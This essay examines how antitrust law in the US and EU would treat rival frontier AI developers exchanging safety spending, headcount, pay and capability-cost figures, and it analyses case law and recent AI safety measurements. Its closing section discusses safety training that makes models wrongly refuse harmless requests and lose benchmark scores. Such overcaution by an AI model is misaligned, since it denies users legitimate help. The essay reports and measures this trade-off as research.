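# Antitrust law and the exchange of AI safety cost figures among rival developers

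## When antitrust law objects to rivals sharing information

Antitrust law (called competition law in Europe) requires competing companies to make their main business decisions separately. Price-fixing is the best-known violation, but courts have also long worried about information exchange, in which competitors share non-public business data directly or through a third party. Companies that know one another's private data may compete less without ever agreeing to. The frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models and include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all devote some money, computing power and staff time to making those models safe. If they told one another how much, they might learn to use those resources better, but they might also learn how little they could get away with devoting to safety.

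Suppose the heads of research at three rival developers, A, B and C, tell one another every quarter what share of their company's computing power went to safety work. In one quarter, the figures are 8 percent at A, 5 percent at B and 3 percent at C. The companies don't publish these figures, and the research heads don't mention prices or promise anything about the next quarter. No court appears to have ruled on an exchange like this one, so its legality depends on principles that judges developed for other industries.

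### An agreement, and an unreasonable one

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The US Department of Justice (DOJ) explained in its *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2026), a brief in a lawsuit over turkey prices, that a plaintiff has to prove that the companies acted in concert and that what they did restrained competition unreasonably. A developer does not violate section 1 if it decides alone to halve its safety budget, or if it reads about a rival's budget in the newspaper and reacts to it.

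Concerted action does not require a signed agreement. A, B and C have signed nothing, but each supplies its figure because it expects the others to supply theirs, and the Supreme Court has treated that kind of expectation as enough to establish concerted action. The companies need not have agreed on what to do with the data.

Courts use one of two tests to decide whether the restraint is unreasonable. Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal without proof of their effects, including agreements between rivals to fix prices, rig bids, divide up markets or limit output. Nearly all other agreements fall under the rule of reason, where the court examines what the agreement actually did and weighs its harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

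One of the antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) objected to any test that lets agencies weigh a non-competition benefit against a loss of competition, and thought that the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* arguably rules out such a test. If that is right, A, B and C could not defend their calls by arguing that they reduced the risk of catastrophe. They would have to show that the calls led to better or cheaper products, which might include safer ones that customers want.

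### Evidence of a hidden deal, or the violation itself

Suppose that within a year all three developers have drifted down to 3 percent, and a customer sues, alleging that they secretly agreed on that number. This would be downward coordination, in which rivals settle, by agreement or mutual observation, on less safety than competition would produce. In this lawsuit, the quarterly calls are evidence of the offence rather than the offence itself, since they gave the three a chance to strike a deal and a way to check that everyone kept to it.

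The customer could also bring a different claim, arguing that the calls themselves weakened competition, without alleging a secret deal. Ryan Danks, a lawyer at WilmerHale, calls this "a rare theory" in *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation*. But the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, let a claim of this type go forward in *Todd v. Exxon* in 2001.

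Buyers of turkey tried both theories against the same companies, with different results. A&O Shearman's *Federal Judge Rules On Summary Judgment* (2026) summarises the decision, which Judge Sunil Harjani issued in Chicago on July 7, 2026. The buyers alleged that processors had agreed to cut supply between 2010 and 2016, which would be illegal per se. They also alleged that the processors' exchange of data through a benchmarking firm was a violation in its own right under the rule of reason. (Benchmarking means comparing one's costs with others' to find waste.) The judge sent the supply claim to trial against three of the five defendants, citing direct communications about production cuts and phrases such as "industry discipline" in internal documents. He dismissed the information-exchange claim against all five because he found no evidence that they had used the anonymised reports as the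 buyers theorised.

In March, the DOJ had argued in a brief to the same court that exchanges of competitively sensitive information are not "presumptively lawful", that they can do harm even when they contain no individual company's data, and that a plaintiff needs no direct econometric evidence of a market-wide price rise. The ruling is in some tension with that brief, although the judge did not have to reject any of these arguments to find the buyers' evidence too thin. Still, an exchange can clearly make enforcers suspicious without a plaintiff being able to prove it harmful. For A, B and C, the ruling suggests that the phone calls are riskier than an anonymous table would be, and that much could depend on what their executives write to colleagues afterwards.

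### Cardboard boxes and wallboard

The leading case on exchanges without a hidden deal is *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969). The defendants were 18 makers of corrugated boxes in the southeastern United States. When one wanted to know what a rival had last charged or quoted a particular customer, it asked, and the rival usually answered, expecting the same favour later. They had no agreed price schedule, the requests were irregular, and any company could drop out. The Supreme Court still found that the exchanges were concerted action and that they violated antitrust law.

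The majority's reasoning depended on market conditions. The defendants shipped about 90 percent of the region's boxes. Boxes made to the same specifications were much alike, so buyers chose on price. Buyers also ordered only what they needed at the time, so a lower price would not make them buy more. In such a market, a firm that cuts its price wins customers only until its rivals match the cut, after which they all sell as many boxes as before for less money. A firm that expects its rivals to learn of a cut right away has little reason to make one. The majority concluded that the exchange had chilled price competition, even though prices were falling throughout the period.

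Three justices dissented. Thurgood Marshall pointed out that the number of producers had grown from 30 to 51 in eight years and that a newcomer needed only $50,000 to $75,000 to start up. He thought it just as logical to expect the smaller and newer firms to undercut the rest. Abe Fortas voted with the majority but wrote separately that he did not read the decision as making such exchanges illegal per se. He was persuaded by evidence that, in most instances, a defendant that obtained a rival's price then quoted substantially the same one.

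Fortas's reading became the law nine years later. *United States v. United States Gypsum Co* (1978) concerned manufacturers of wallboard. Quimbee's case summary, *United States v. United States Gypsum Co*, describes the industry as highly concentrated and the product as essentially identical from one maker to the next. The manufacturers had telephoned each other to verify the prices they were offering customers. They said they did so to comply with the Robinson-Patman Act, which restricts price discrimination. The Court refused to exempt the calls on that ground, which suggests that a respectable purpose does not take an exchange outside the Sherman Act. But it also stated that exchanges of price data are not illegal per se and can sometimes make a market more competitive. It told judges to look above all at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information to distinguish harmful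 exchanges from harmless ones.

The information shared in a lawful exchange can differ greatly from that shared in an unlawful one. In *Container*, the majority contrasted the box makers' exchanges with a trade association's report in *Maple Flooring* (1925), which the Court had allowed. That report gave the average cost to all members and did not identify the parties to any transaction.

The structure of the three developers' market supports arguments on both sides. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and entry costs far more than $75,000, so Marshall's main reason for not worrying doesn't apply. But models differ in ways that customers notice, and lower prices probably do bring in new demand, so a developer that undercuts its rivals can gain more than a brief advantage. The information exchanged, a share of computing power, is very different from both a price quoted to a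 named customer and an anonymous average. A court could reasonably rule for or against the developers, and would want evidence of what they did with the numbers.

### The features that US enforcers look for

The DOJ's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) gives the most detailed recent account of the government's concerns. The DOJ filed it in May to explain a proposed settlement with Agri Stats, a company that compiled data for meat processors. Its central idea is "market observability", the extent to which firms can observe their competitors' strategic choices. Observability can harm competition even without collusion, because a firm may not make a move if it expects rivals to see it and respond. It also helps firms that are already colluding to detect and punish cheating, and makes collusion more tempting to other firms because an agreement would be easier to maintain.

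The DOJ lists four features that raise observability. It treats one-sided access as a further problem, and counts all five among the hallmarks of a harmful exchange:

- Sensitive. Competitively sensitive information is data that would let a firm predict or influence a rival's decisions on price, output, quality or investment. The DOJ singles out prices, output and costs.
- Granular. A figure for one company, customer, product or region generally reveals more than an industry average. The DOJ adds that averages and anonymous figures can still carry risk.
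- Recent. Fresh data describes the market as it stands and leaves time to respond. Data several months old can do the same where contracts come up for renewal only once or twice a year.
- Reliable. Rivals act on numbers they trust, and a third party that audits the data and names its sources gives them grounds for trust.
- Available to one side only. When sellers can see the data and buyers cannot, sellers negotiate with an advantage.

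These factors are matters of degree, and the DOJ insists on judging each exchange on its own facts. The quarterly calls raise concerns about granularity, since each figure belongs to one named company, and about one-sidedness, since customers never hear the figures. Recency is harder to judge. A quarter is a long time in this industry, but a developer that has committed its computing power a year ahead cannot easily change course, so an old figure may still be accurate. The calls look fairly harmless on reliability, because nobody audits the figures and the three companies may not even mean the same thing by "safety work". The obvious fix, a common definition and an outside auditor, would make the figures more useful for safety but also more suspect under antitrust law.

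### Why costs belong on the list

Rivals can raise antitrust concerns by sharing costs even if they don't discuss prices. According to the DOJ, costs are closely tied to pricing, so a firm that knows a rival's costs can better predict what the rival will charge.

A textbook model makes the inference exact. Two firms sell the same product, and the market price equals *a* minus the total quantity they sell, where *a* stands for the strength of demand. If each firm chooses the quantity that maximises its own profit, given what the other sells, its output works out as:

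(*a* − 2 × its own unit cost + its rival's unit cost) ÷ 3

Let *a* be 100 and let both firms have a unit cost of 10. Each sells 30 units, and the price is 40. Suppose instead that one firm's cost is 16 and both firms know it. The higher-cost firm sells 26 units, the other sells 32, and the price is 42. Neither firm has disclosed a price or a production plan, yet either could have calculated both. AI companies do not sell identical products and cannot observe demand as precisely, but the inference still runs from costs to output and from output to price.

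A percentage of computing power alone reveals less than a unit cost does, because B would also need to know how much computing power A has in total and what A does with the rest. If B can estimate both from other sources, the percentage starts to reveal how much A is investing in its next model.

Some costs are also prices in another market. A salary is a cost to an oil company, but it is also the price of an engineer's work, and employers are supposed to compete over it. Quimbee's *Todd v. Exxon Corporation* describes a case in which Exxon and 13 other oil companies, which together made up 80 to 90 percent of the industry, shared salary data through a consultant. An employee sued, claiming that the exchange had held down pay. Frontier developers that compared what they pay safety researchers would run into the same problem, even if the comparison had no effect on what they charge for their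 models.

The DOJ accepts that sharing can help a less efficient firm learn how a more efficient one operates. But it cautions that the more efficient firm has less reason to invest in an improvement that rivals will copy quickly.

### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and "concerted practices" between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. A concerted practice is looser than an agreement and arises when companies knowingly replace the risks of competing with practical cooperation. A restriction "by object" is the closest European equivalent of a per se violation, because the authority need not prove any effect on the market. The companies can still try to justify the arrangement by showing gains that consumers share.

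The European Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, its general guidance on cooperation between competitors, have a chapter on information exchange. The Commission needs less contact between competitors to find an infringement than section 1 seems to require. If A alone disclosed its plans, and B and C listened without objecting and carried on in the market, the Commission would presume that they had taken the plans into account. Its examples of exchanges that can restrict competition by object include not only prices and production capacity but also future product characteristics that matter to consumers, and a model's safety could well be one.

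In July 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Banco BPN/BIC Português* that an exchange of information can by itself restrict competition by object if the information is both confidential and strategic. The case concerned banks in Portugal that had for years given one another information about their lending, including the interest margins they intended to charge and how much each had lent the month before. The Portuguese authority had not accused them of agreeing on anything else. Information is strategic if, combined with what the participants already know, it can reveal what a rival intends to do about something on which the companies compete. Future interest margins met that test.

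The definition is not limited to prices. A, B and C keep their figures confidential, so the dispute would be over whether last quarter's share of computing power reveals next quarter's plans, which it might not. If they told one another what share they intended to spend next year, their exchange would be much closer to that of the Portuguese banks.

European enforcers are more relaxed than US agencies about some cooperation for public purposes. *Proceed With Caution* (Legal 500, 2026), by lawyers at Mayer Brown, reports that US agencies have scrutinised joint sustainability initiatives, while the EU's revised guidelines recognise that many sustainability agreements fall outside the cartel prohibition. It is unclear whether the Commission would be as tolerant of cooperation on AI safety.

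### Missing guidance in the United States

American companies used to have more official guidance on sharing information. In the 1990s the DOJ and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal antitrust agency, issued policy statements on health care that described "safety zones", including conditions under which they would not normally challenge a survey of prices or costs. Lawyers in other industries relied on them too. The DOJ withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC did the same in July. The agencies' general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, issued in 2000, also contained safety zones, which the law firm Pillsbury describes as a way to make enforcement more predictable. Both agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024. According to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, they did so because the document no longer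 offered reliable guidance for modern markets. The withdrawals deprived companies of some reassurance but did not change section 1 or the decisions under it.

In February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into what should replace the guidelines. Their request for comments, DOJ and FTC (2026), acknowledged that the withdrawal had "left the industry without guidance in this important area", and the FTC asked for views on subjects including information and data sharing. On July 1 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still in progress. As of early December 2026, the agencies appear not to have published new guidelines, even in draft.

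A senior US official has said that enforcers need to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The experts whose answers the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published on November 17 mostly opposed a special exemption but wanted guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the DOJ tells a company in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. A, B and C could ask for one before their next call. A favourable letter would state the DOJ's present intentions, but a customer could still sue for three times its losses.

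## What safety spending and staffing figures measure and reveal

Before A, B and C could ask the DOJ to review their calls, they would have to explain what their percentages measure. Safety spending is the money, computing power and staff time that a developer devotes to making its models safe, but that definition leaves open which activities count and how to add them together. A developer that owns its chips and one that rents them can record very different costs for the same experiment. Counting chip-hours instead of dollars doesn't solve this, because an hour on a new chip provides much more computation than an hour on an old one. Counting people favours companies whose safety work needs many researchers and few chips.

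### Work with more than one purpose

Suppose an accountant at A counts only the work that A would drop if it cared about nothing but profit. The total then excludes a refusal system that A built to avoid lawsuits, even though the system makes the model safer. If the accountant instead counts everything that makes harm less likely, the total includes much of the ordinary cost of running a software company.

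Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, illustrates the difficulty. It might one day help developers detect that a model is deceiving its users, but it can also help engineers find out why a model keeps failing at arithmetic. Similarly, developer A can use an evaluation of whether a model can break into computer networks to learn whether the model needs stronger safeguards and how good a product A could sell to security firms.

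Security and content moderation raise a different problem, because companies with no particular interest in AI safety also pay for them. Protecting a model from theft is plausibly safety work, since thieves could strip out its safeguards. But the model is also A's most valuable asset, so A would guard it anyway. Moderation protects users from scams and abusive images, as it does on any large website, and a researcher who worries mainly about losing control of advanced AI might not count it as safety work at all.

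Training is the hardest item to divide. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, describes how they trained GPT-3, an early language model, on people's ratings of its answers. The trained models gave fewer false and toxic answers and were also much more useful. People preferred the answers of a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. Accountants call the cost of a process with two products a joint cost, and any formula for splitting it is partly arbitrary. A could assign to safety all of this training cost, half of it, or only the extra cost of the examples that teach the model to refuse.

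It is also somewhat unclear whose spending counts. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's twice-yearly assessment, includes companies' answers to a survey. Asked in the survey about its plans for keeping advanced AI controllable, OpenAI mentioned that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, had committed $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience". The foundation planned to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year of March 2026. Anyone calculating OpenAI's safety spending would have to decide how much of that money is for safety and whether to include a foundation's grants.

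### One budget, several safety shares

The invented budget below shows how much these choices matter. A developer spends $10 billion a year, including $5 billion on research and development. In the table, alignment research means work on getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend, and control research means work on preventing harm from models that don't.

| Work | Cost ($ million) | Running total ($ million) | Running total as a share of all spending |
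| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment and control research | 150 | 150 | 1.5% |
| Interpretability research | 50 | 200 | 2% |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 100 | 300 | 3% |
| Classifiers that screen requests and answers | 200 | 500 | 5% |
| Content moderation | 300 | 800 | 8% |
| Security | 300 | 1,100 | 11% |
| Training on human feedback | 500 | 1,600 | 16% |

The developer can truthfully report a safety share of 1.5 percent or 16 percent from the same budget. If the research heads of A, B and C had compared spending rather than computing power, their figures of 8, 5 and 3 percent could all have come from companies with this budget.

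The percentage also depends on the denominator. The first three rows come to 3 percent of all spending but 6 percent of research and development spending. As a developer serves more customers each year, the first percentage will fall even if its research labs don't change.

A rival that receives only the percentage therefore can't tell a spending cut from a change in bookkeeping. If A's figure drops from 8 percent to 5, A may have dismissed its moderators or started counting them under customer service. Sending the whole table would remove that doubt, but it would also show the rival how much A spends on each kind of work.

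### Research teams and the cost of each request

A safety research team is mostly a fixed cost, because a developer pays the same for it whether customers send a million requests or a billion. A classifier that screens each request adds to marginal cost, the cost of serving one more request. Developers also have running costs, such as the computing overhead of about 20 percent that OpenAI attributes to its new safety monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). How much such a cost affects prices depends on whether it grows with customers' requests or with the company's own research.

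In the textbook model used earlier, each of the two firms has a unit cost of 10, sells 30 units at a price of 40, and earns a profit of 900. Suppose one firm adds a safeguard that costs 1 per unit. Its output falls to about 29.3, its rival's rises to about 30.3, and the price rises to about 40.3. If the firm instead spends 100 on a research team, both firms still sell 30 units at a price of 40, and only its own profit changes, falling to 800.

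The classifier's cost per request helps a rival predict developer A's prices, but the research payroll mostly doesn't. The payroll can still matter over several years, because A can't spend that money on training its next model.

Commentators already draw conclusions about pricing from public cost data. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, its accounts showed how much it spent on computing and infrastructure. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculated that this spending had fallen from about $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, and predicted that OpenAI "will price against" those economics. That ratio covers the whole company, whereas a figure for safeguards alone would let a rival estimate how much cheaper Anthropic's service could become if the company weakened its safeguards.

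### Last year's total and next year's budget

If developer A discloses that it spent $300 million on safety last year, its rival B learns something about A's priorities but little about its plans. If A also discloses that it will spend $150 million next year, B learns that A plans to halve its spending and can cut its own before customers notice any difference. Past and planned figures are harder to distinguish in this way when budgets barely change from year to year, because last year's total is then a good forecast.

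Detailed figures could also reveal release dates. Developers do much of their safety testing shortly before they release a model, so a jump in A's evaluation spending in March might mean a launch in April. B could release its own model sooner or prepare a price cut for the same week. An annual total would hide the jump, but a quarterly total might not.

A rival can learn more from a change in the total if it knows where the resources came from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If extra safety work takes computing power from customers, they get less service but new capabilities arrive on schedule. If it takes computing power from capability research, new capabilities arrive later. Gan compares the two sources of computing power for a regulator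 and doesn't measure what real companies do, but a rival could reason the same way. If B learned that A had doubled its safety share by taking computing power from capability research, B might expect to have more time before A's next model.

Even a bare percentage can reveal strategy to a rival that has other information. Suppose B has worked out, perhaps from former employees, that A's safety teams use about 8,000 chips. If A reports that safety work uses 8 percent of its chips, B can calculate that A has about 100,000 in all. If the share later falls to 4 percent and the safety teams still use 8,000, A must now have about 200,000, and B can guess that a very large training run is under way. B has then learned A's capacity, one of the most sensitive facts in any industry, from a safety disclosure.

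### OpenAI's 20 percent

The best-known safety spending figure is a promise OpenAI made in July 2023, when it created its Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI said it would devote to the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", where compute means computing power. It disbanded the team less than a year later, when about 25 people remained on it. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team, it never received anything close to 20 percent and OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

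One of those people told Kahn that there had never been a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 20 percent every year for four years, or 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

The phrase "secured to date" ties the promise to the computing power that OpenAI had in July 2023. If that was 100 units, the promise was for 20 units, or 5 a year. If the company then used 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth, the team's share would fall from 5 percent to 0.6 percent. OpenAI would have kept its promise while giving the team 1.3 percent of the computing power it used over the four years.

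Tech Brew, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation, put the team's actual share of computing power at 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. That is far less than most readers of the announcement would have expected. It is harder to say whether OpenAI strictly broke its promise, because under one reading it could leave most of the computing power until the fourth year, and the team lasted less than a year. A rival that had relied on the 20 percent figure would have badly overestimated OpenAI's effort.

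### Other published figures

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. The invented developer spends 6 percent of its research budget on the first three rows of the table, but it would reach 32 percent and almost meet the target if all seven rows counted. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares of computing power for safety research, according to Gan. Any such rule would need to define what counts as safety, and companies would have a reason to lobby for a broad definition.

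The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a safety and security chapter. Companies that sign it commit to giving the people responsible for managing the most serious risks staff, money, information and computing power appropriate to the risks of the company's models. The code sets no percentage for safety spending, so a developer can comply without telling its rivals what it spends.

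In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three kinds of measurement that developers could make public, including the allocation of computing power. Anthropic also published the most specific recent figure, estimating that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reported. Safety's share of all Anthropic's computing power is presumably lower, because the estimate counts only computing power used for research and development. The week could also be unusual if a large training run or a round of safety tests fell in it. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the measurements, which would make them more trustworthy to the public and competitors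 but would not settle whether publication removes the antitrust concern.

Anthropic's share prospectus does not seem to give a dollar figure for safety spending. The opening pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explain that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI, but they give no amount for safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main takeaways from the filing, including roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, and none is a safety budget. It also concludes that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. US accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development expense, but not to separate safety research from the rest.

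Outsiders who can't see AI companies' safety budgets have tried to estimate effort from what the companies publish. The blog post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind into safety and other subjects. Anthropic's safety share fell steadily, while OpenAI's rose. But the blogger acknowledged that Anthropic's safety research might not have shrunk, since the company may have been writing more about its products. The method also gives a short announcement the same weight as a year's research.

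### Counting safety staff

Safety headcount and safety spending both depend on what a developer counts as safety work. Headcount seems easier to measure because it doesn't require pricing chip-hours, but an engineer who spends two days a week on refusal training could still count as one safety employee, two-fifths of one, or none.

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made what the column calls "a rough estimate" of safety staffing in March. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. The counts range from two or three people reported at xAI to about 200 at OpenAI. Mentat also notes that the count does not define "safety role", although alignment research, content moderation and policy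 are different jobs.

The companies have been reluctant to supply better numbers. In the survey for its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to give the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each safety team, count each person only once, and distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. The Chinese developer Z.ai answered "10+" for a team that works on product safety, such as preventing users from getting round a model's restrictions.

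That index's panel of seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, giving Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C. The indicators include testing, whistleblower protection and published safety frameworks, and none mentions spending or headcount in its title. A company could raise its grade by publishing more about its existing practices, without hiring anyone, although the index is sometimes taken as a measure of how much companies invest in safety.

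### Pay and hiring plans

If developer A tells its rival B that it has 200 safety researchers, B learns roughly the same thing as it would from A's total safety spending. If A tells B what it pays them, B learns what it would have to offer to hire them away, and whether it is offering more than it needs to. Suppose B was about to raise its safety researchers' pay by 10 percent to stop them from leaving. If it learns that A and C have each budgeted for 4 percent, it might decide that 5 percent is enough, at the researchers' expense.

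The plaintiff alleged this kind of harm in *Todd v. Exxon*, the 2001 case about salary data in the oil industry. The trial court had dismissed the complaint, partly because it did not accept that such a varied group of professional and technical employees belonged to a single labour market. The Second Circuit reversed that decision in an opinion by Sonia Sotomayor, now a Supreme Court justice. It considered whether employees regarded jobs outside the industry as good substitutes for their own, not whether a geologist could do a lawyer's work.

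By that standard, safety researchers at frontier developers could be a separate labor market. Studying the most capable models requires access to them and a great deal of computing power, which universities can rarely offer. But many safety researchers could move to capability research, at the same company or at one outside the exchange, and that would limit how far A, B and C could hold down their pay. A court would want to know how often researchers make such moves.

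The Second Circuit was also troubled by the kind of data the oil companies had allegedly shared, which included current salaries and budgets for future raises. Company representatives met to discuss the data but did not give it to their employees, who might have used it to bargain. The court did not decide whether the companies had broken the law, but almost every feature it found suspicious would be present if three research heads compared salary budgets on a quarterly call.

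In January 2025 the US FTC and DOJ issued similar warnings in *Antitrust Guidelines for Business Activities Affecting Workers*, which explains that companies can compete for the same workers even if they sell different products. Under the guidelines, exchanging pay information, even through a third party or an algorithm, can be illegal if it harms or is likely to harm competition for workers. Agreements to fix pay or not to hire one another's staff can be crimes.

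The FTC approved the guidelines by three votes to two, days before a change of administration. Andrew Ferguson, who became its chair that month, voted against them, objecting mainly to the timing. The agencies still appear to have left them in place, although they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors. The guidelines describe how the agencies read the law and do not bind courts.

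In 2010 the DOJ sued Google, Apple, Intel and three other companies over agreements not to approach one another's employees, and the companies settled. Exchanging safety headcounts is far from such an agreement, but if the numbers come with names, departure rates or pay bands, they could help companies run one. Departure figures can be sensitive even without names. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the company's staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left by August of that year. A rival could see such a figure as a chance to recruit, but several rivals that saw one another's figures every quarter might prefer to stop recruiting from each other.

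Hiring plans reveal the most about strategy. Companies already disclose some of them by advertising jobs, and *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) shows how much an outsider can learn from the advertisements. In early March 2026 OpenAI had 15 open roles for a consumer device, including one for an engineer to work on a camera. It also had 21 roles connected with designing its own chips, while Anthropic had none. Sales and related jobs made up 31 percent of Anthropic's openings, and research made up 12 percent. At OpenAI the shares were 28 and 7 percent.

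Denain and Hutcheson caution that a job advertisement doesn't show how many people a company already has on a team or how many it will hire. One listing could lead to ten hires or to none. A private exchange of hiring plans would provide this missing information. If developer A told developer B that it would hire 40 robot safety specialists by June, B would learn about a future product and its likely timing, and that A would soon be competing for a small group of people.

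### Is a percentage too crude to coordinate on?

A defender of the quarterly calls could argue that a single number does very little to help rivals reduce safety together. To do that, companies would have to know what each was supposed to do and notice when one of them did something else. A share of spending doesn't specify which safeguards to weaken. The companies define it differently, and any of them can change it by moving moderators to another department. Two developers with the same share could also sell products that differ greatly in safety, because one has better researchers or spends more wisely. The 20 percent pledge supports this argument, since even people close to the team could not say exactly what OpenAI had promised.

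But a ratio is attractive as a target because it leaves out so much detail. Prices for AI models vary with speed, length of answer and type of customer, and a cartel would have to negotiate over all of them. A ratio such as three percent is quick to propose and applies equally to large and small companies. They can agree on it without revealing technical methods or deciding which risks matter most. People who want to influence a complicated activity often choose a round fraction, which is probably why OpenAI chose a fifth and Bengio and colleagues chose a third. People who wanted less safety could do the same.

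The figures may affect spending even if the companies have no agreement and nobody detects or punishes cheating. A's finance director, seeing A's 8 percent beside C's 3 percent, can ask why A spends so much more. A's research head may reply that C leaves out moderation and screening. That could well be true, but the research head has to prove it to someone who wants to cut the budget.

Companies could therefore easily agree on a bare annual percentage, but they would struggle to check whether everyone was keeping to it, so it would be of little use to a disciplined cartel. The more likely danger is that companies gradually drift towards the lowest number in the group. A quarterly breakdown by type of work that included next year's budget would make an agreement easier to enforce, because companies could see who had cut what and respond within the year.

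## What safeguards cost in capability

Safety spending measures what a developer puts into making its models safe. Capability cost measures what the resulting safeguards take away in performance, speed, price or time to release. The two can be very different. Developer A might spend $50 million on a classifier that customers never notice, while B makes its model much worse at mathematics with a training run that costs a few dollars. If the research heads of A, B and C started comparing capability costs on their quarterly calls, they could mean any of five things:

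- Lower test scores. The model gets fewer answers right on tests of mathematics, science, programming or other skills.
- Wrong refusals. The model, or a classifier attached to it, turns down harmless requests.
- Extra computing power. Each request uses more chip time because another system has to check it.
- Slower answers. Users wait longer for the first word or the last.
- Delayed release. The developer postpones or cancels a model that it could otherwise have sold.

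Developers can often reduce one part of the capability cost by increasing another. For example, a larger classifier uses more computing power but may be better at recognising harmless requests. If developer A reported a capability cost of 5 percent without saying which part it had measured, developer B would learn almost nothing.

### From alignment tax to safety tax

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Amanda Askell and colleagues with the first study of the "alignment tax", in 2021. The term refers to the possibility that safety training makes a model perform worse. Ouyang and colleagues used it in 2022, when their training on human feedback lowered GPT-3's scores on some translation and reading tests. They recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into training. In 2025, a group at Georgia Tech used the name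 "safety tax" for a similar loss in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

Recent papers calculate the tax by subtracting a model's score after safety training from an earlier score, but they don't all use the same earlier score. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses the score after the model's initial training on text. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses a reasoning model's score just before safety training, and counts the tax as zero if the score holds steady or rises. Suppose a model scores 50 after its initial training, 70 after it learns to reason and 66 after safety training. The first definition, read literally, gives a gain of 16 points, while the second gives a tax of 4.

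Researchers also disagree about whether the tax is avoidable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax by stating that safety training will "inevitably" reduce general performance. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, notes that the studies measure different things under particular conditions and finds no basis for assuming that a loss is unavoidable. The results so far fit the 2026 survey better, because the size of the loss varies so much with the method.

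### Lower test scores

In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues at Georgia Tech further trained two copies of s1.1-32B, a public reasoning model, each on a different set of 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful questions. The first set, DirectRefusal, which they wrote, pairs each question with a short, fixed line of reasoning and a refusal. The second, SafeChain, comes from another group and contains much longer reasoning. They then gave the models two mathematics tests and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and measured how often the models gave harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions.

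| Version of the model | Average score on the three tests | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After it learned to reason | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal training almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered the average score by 30.9 points, leaving the model worse at these tests than before it had learned to reason. SafeChain training lowered the score by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the questions. DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight chips and SafeChain training took about fifteen, so a safety budget would not show that the shorter run did much more damage to the model's scores.

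The experiment probably overstates what a frontier developer would lose. Huang and colleagues did all the reasoning training first and then a short burst of safety training, a procedure they describe as simplified. A developer with more time could mix the two, or stop the safety training when scores began to fall. One of the mathematics tests also has only 30 questions, so each is worth more than 3 points.

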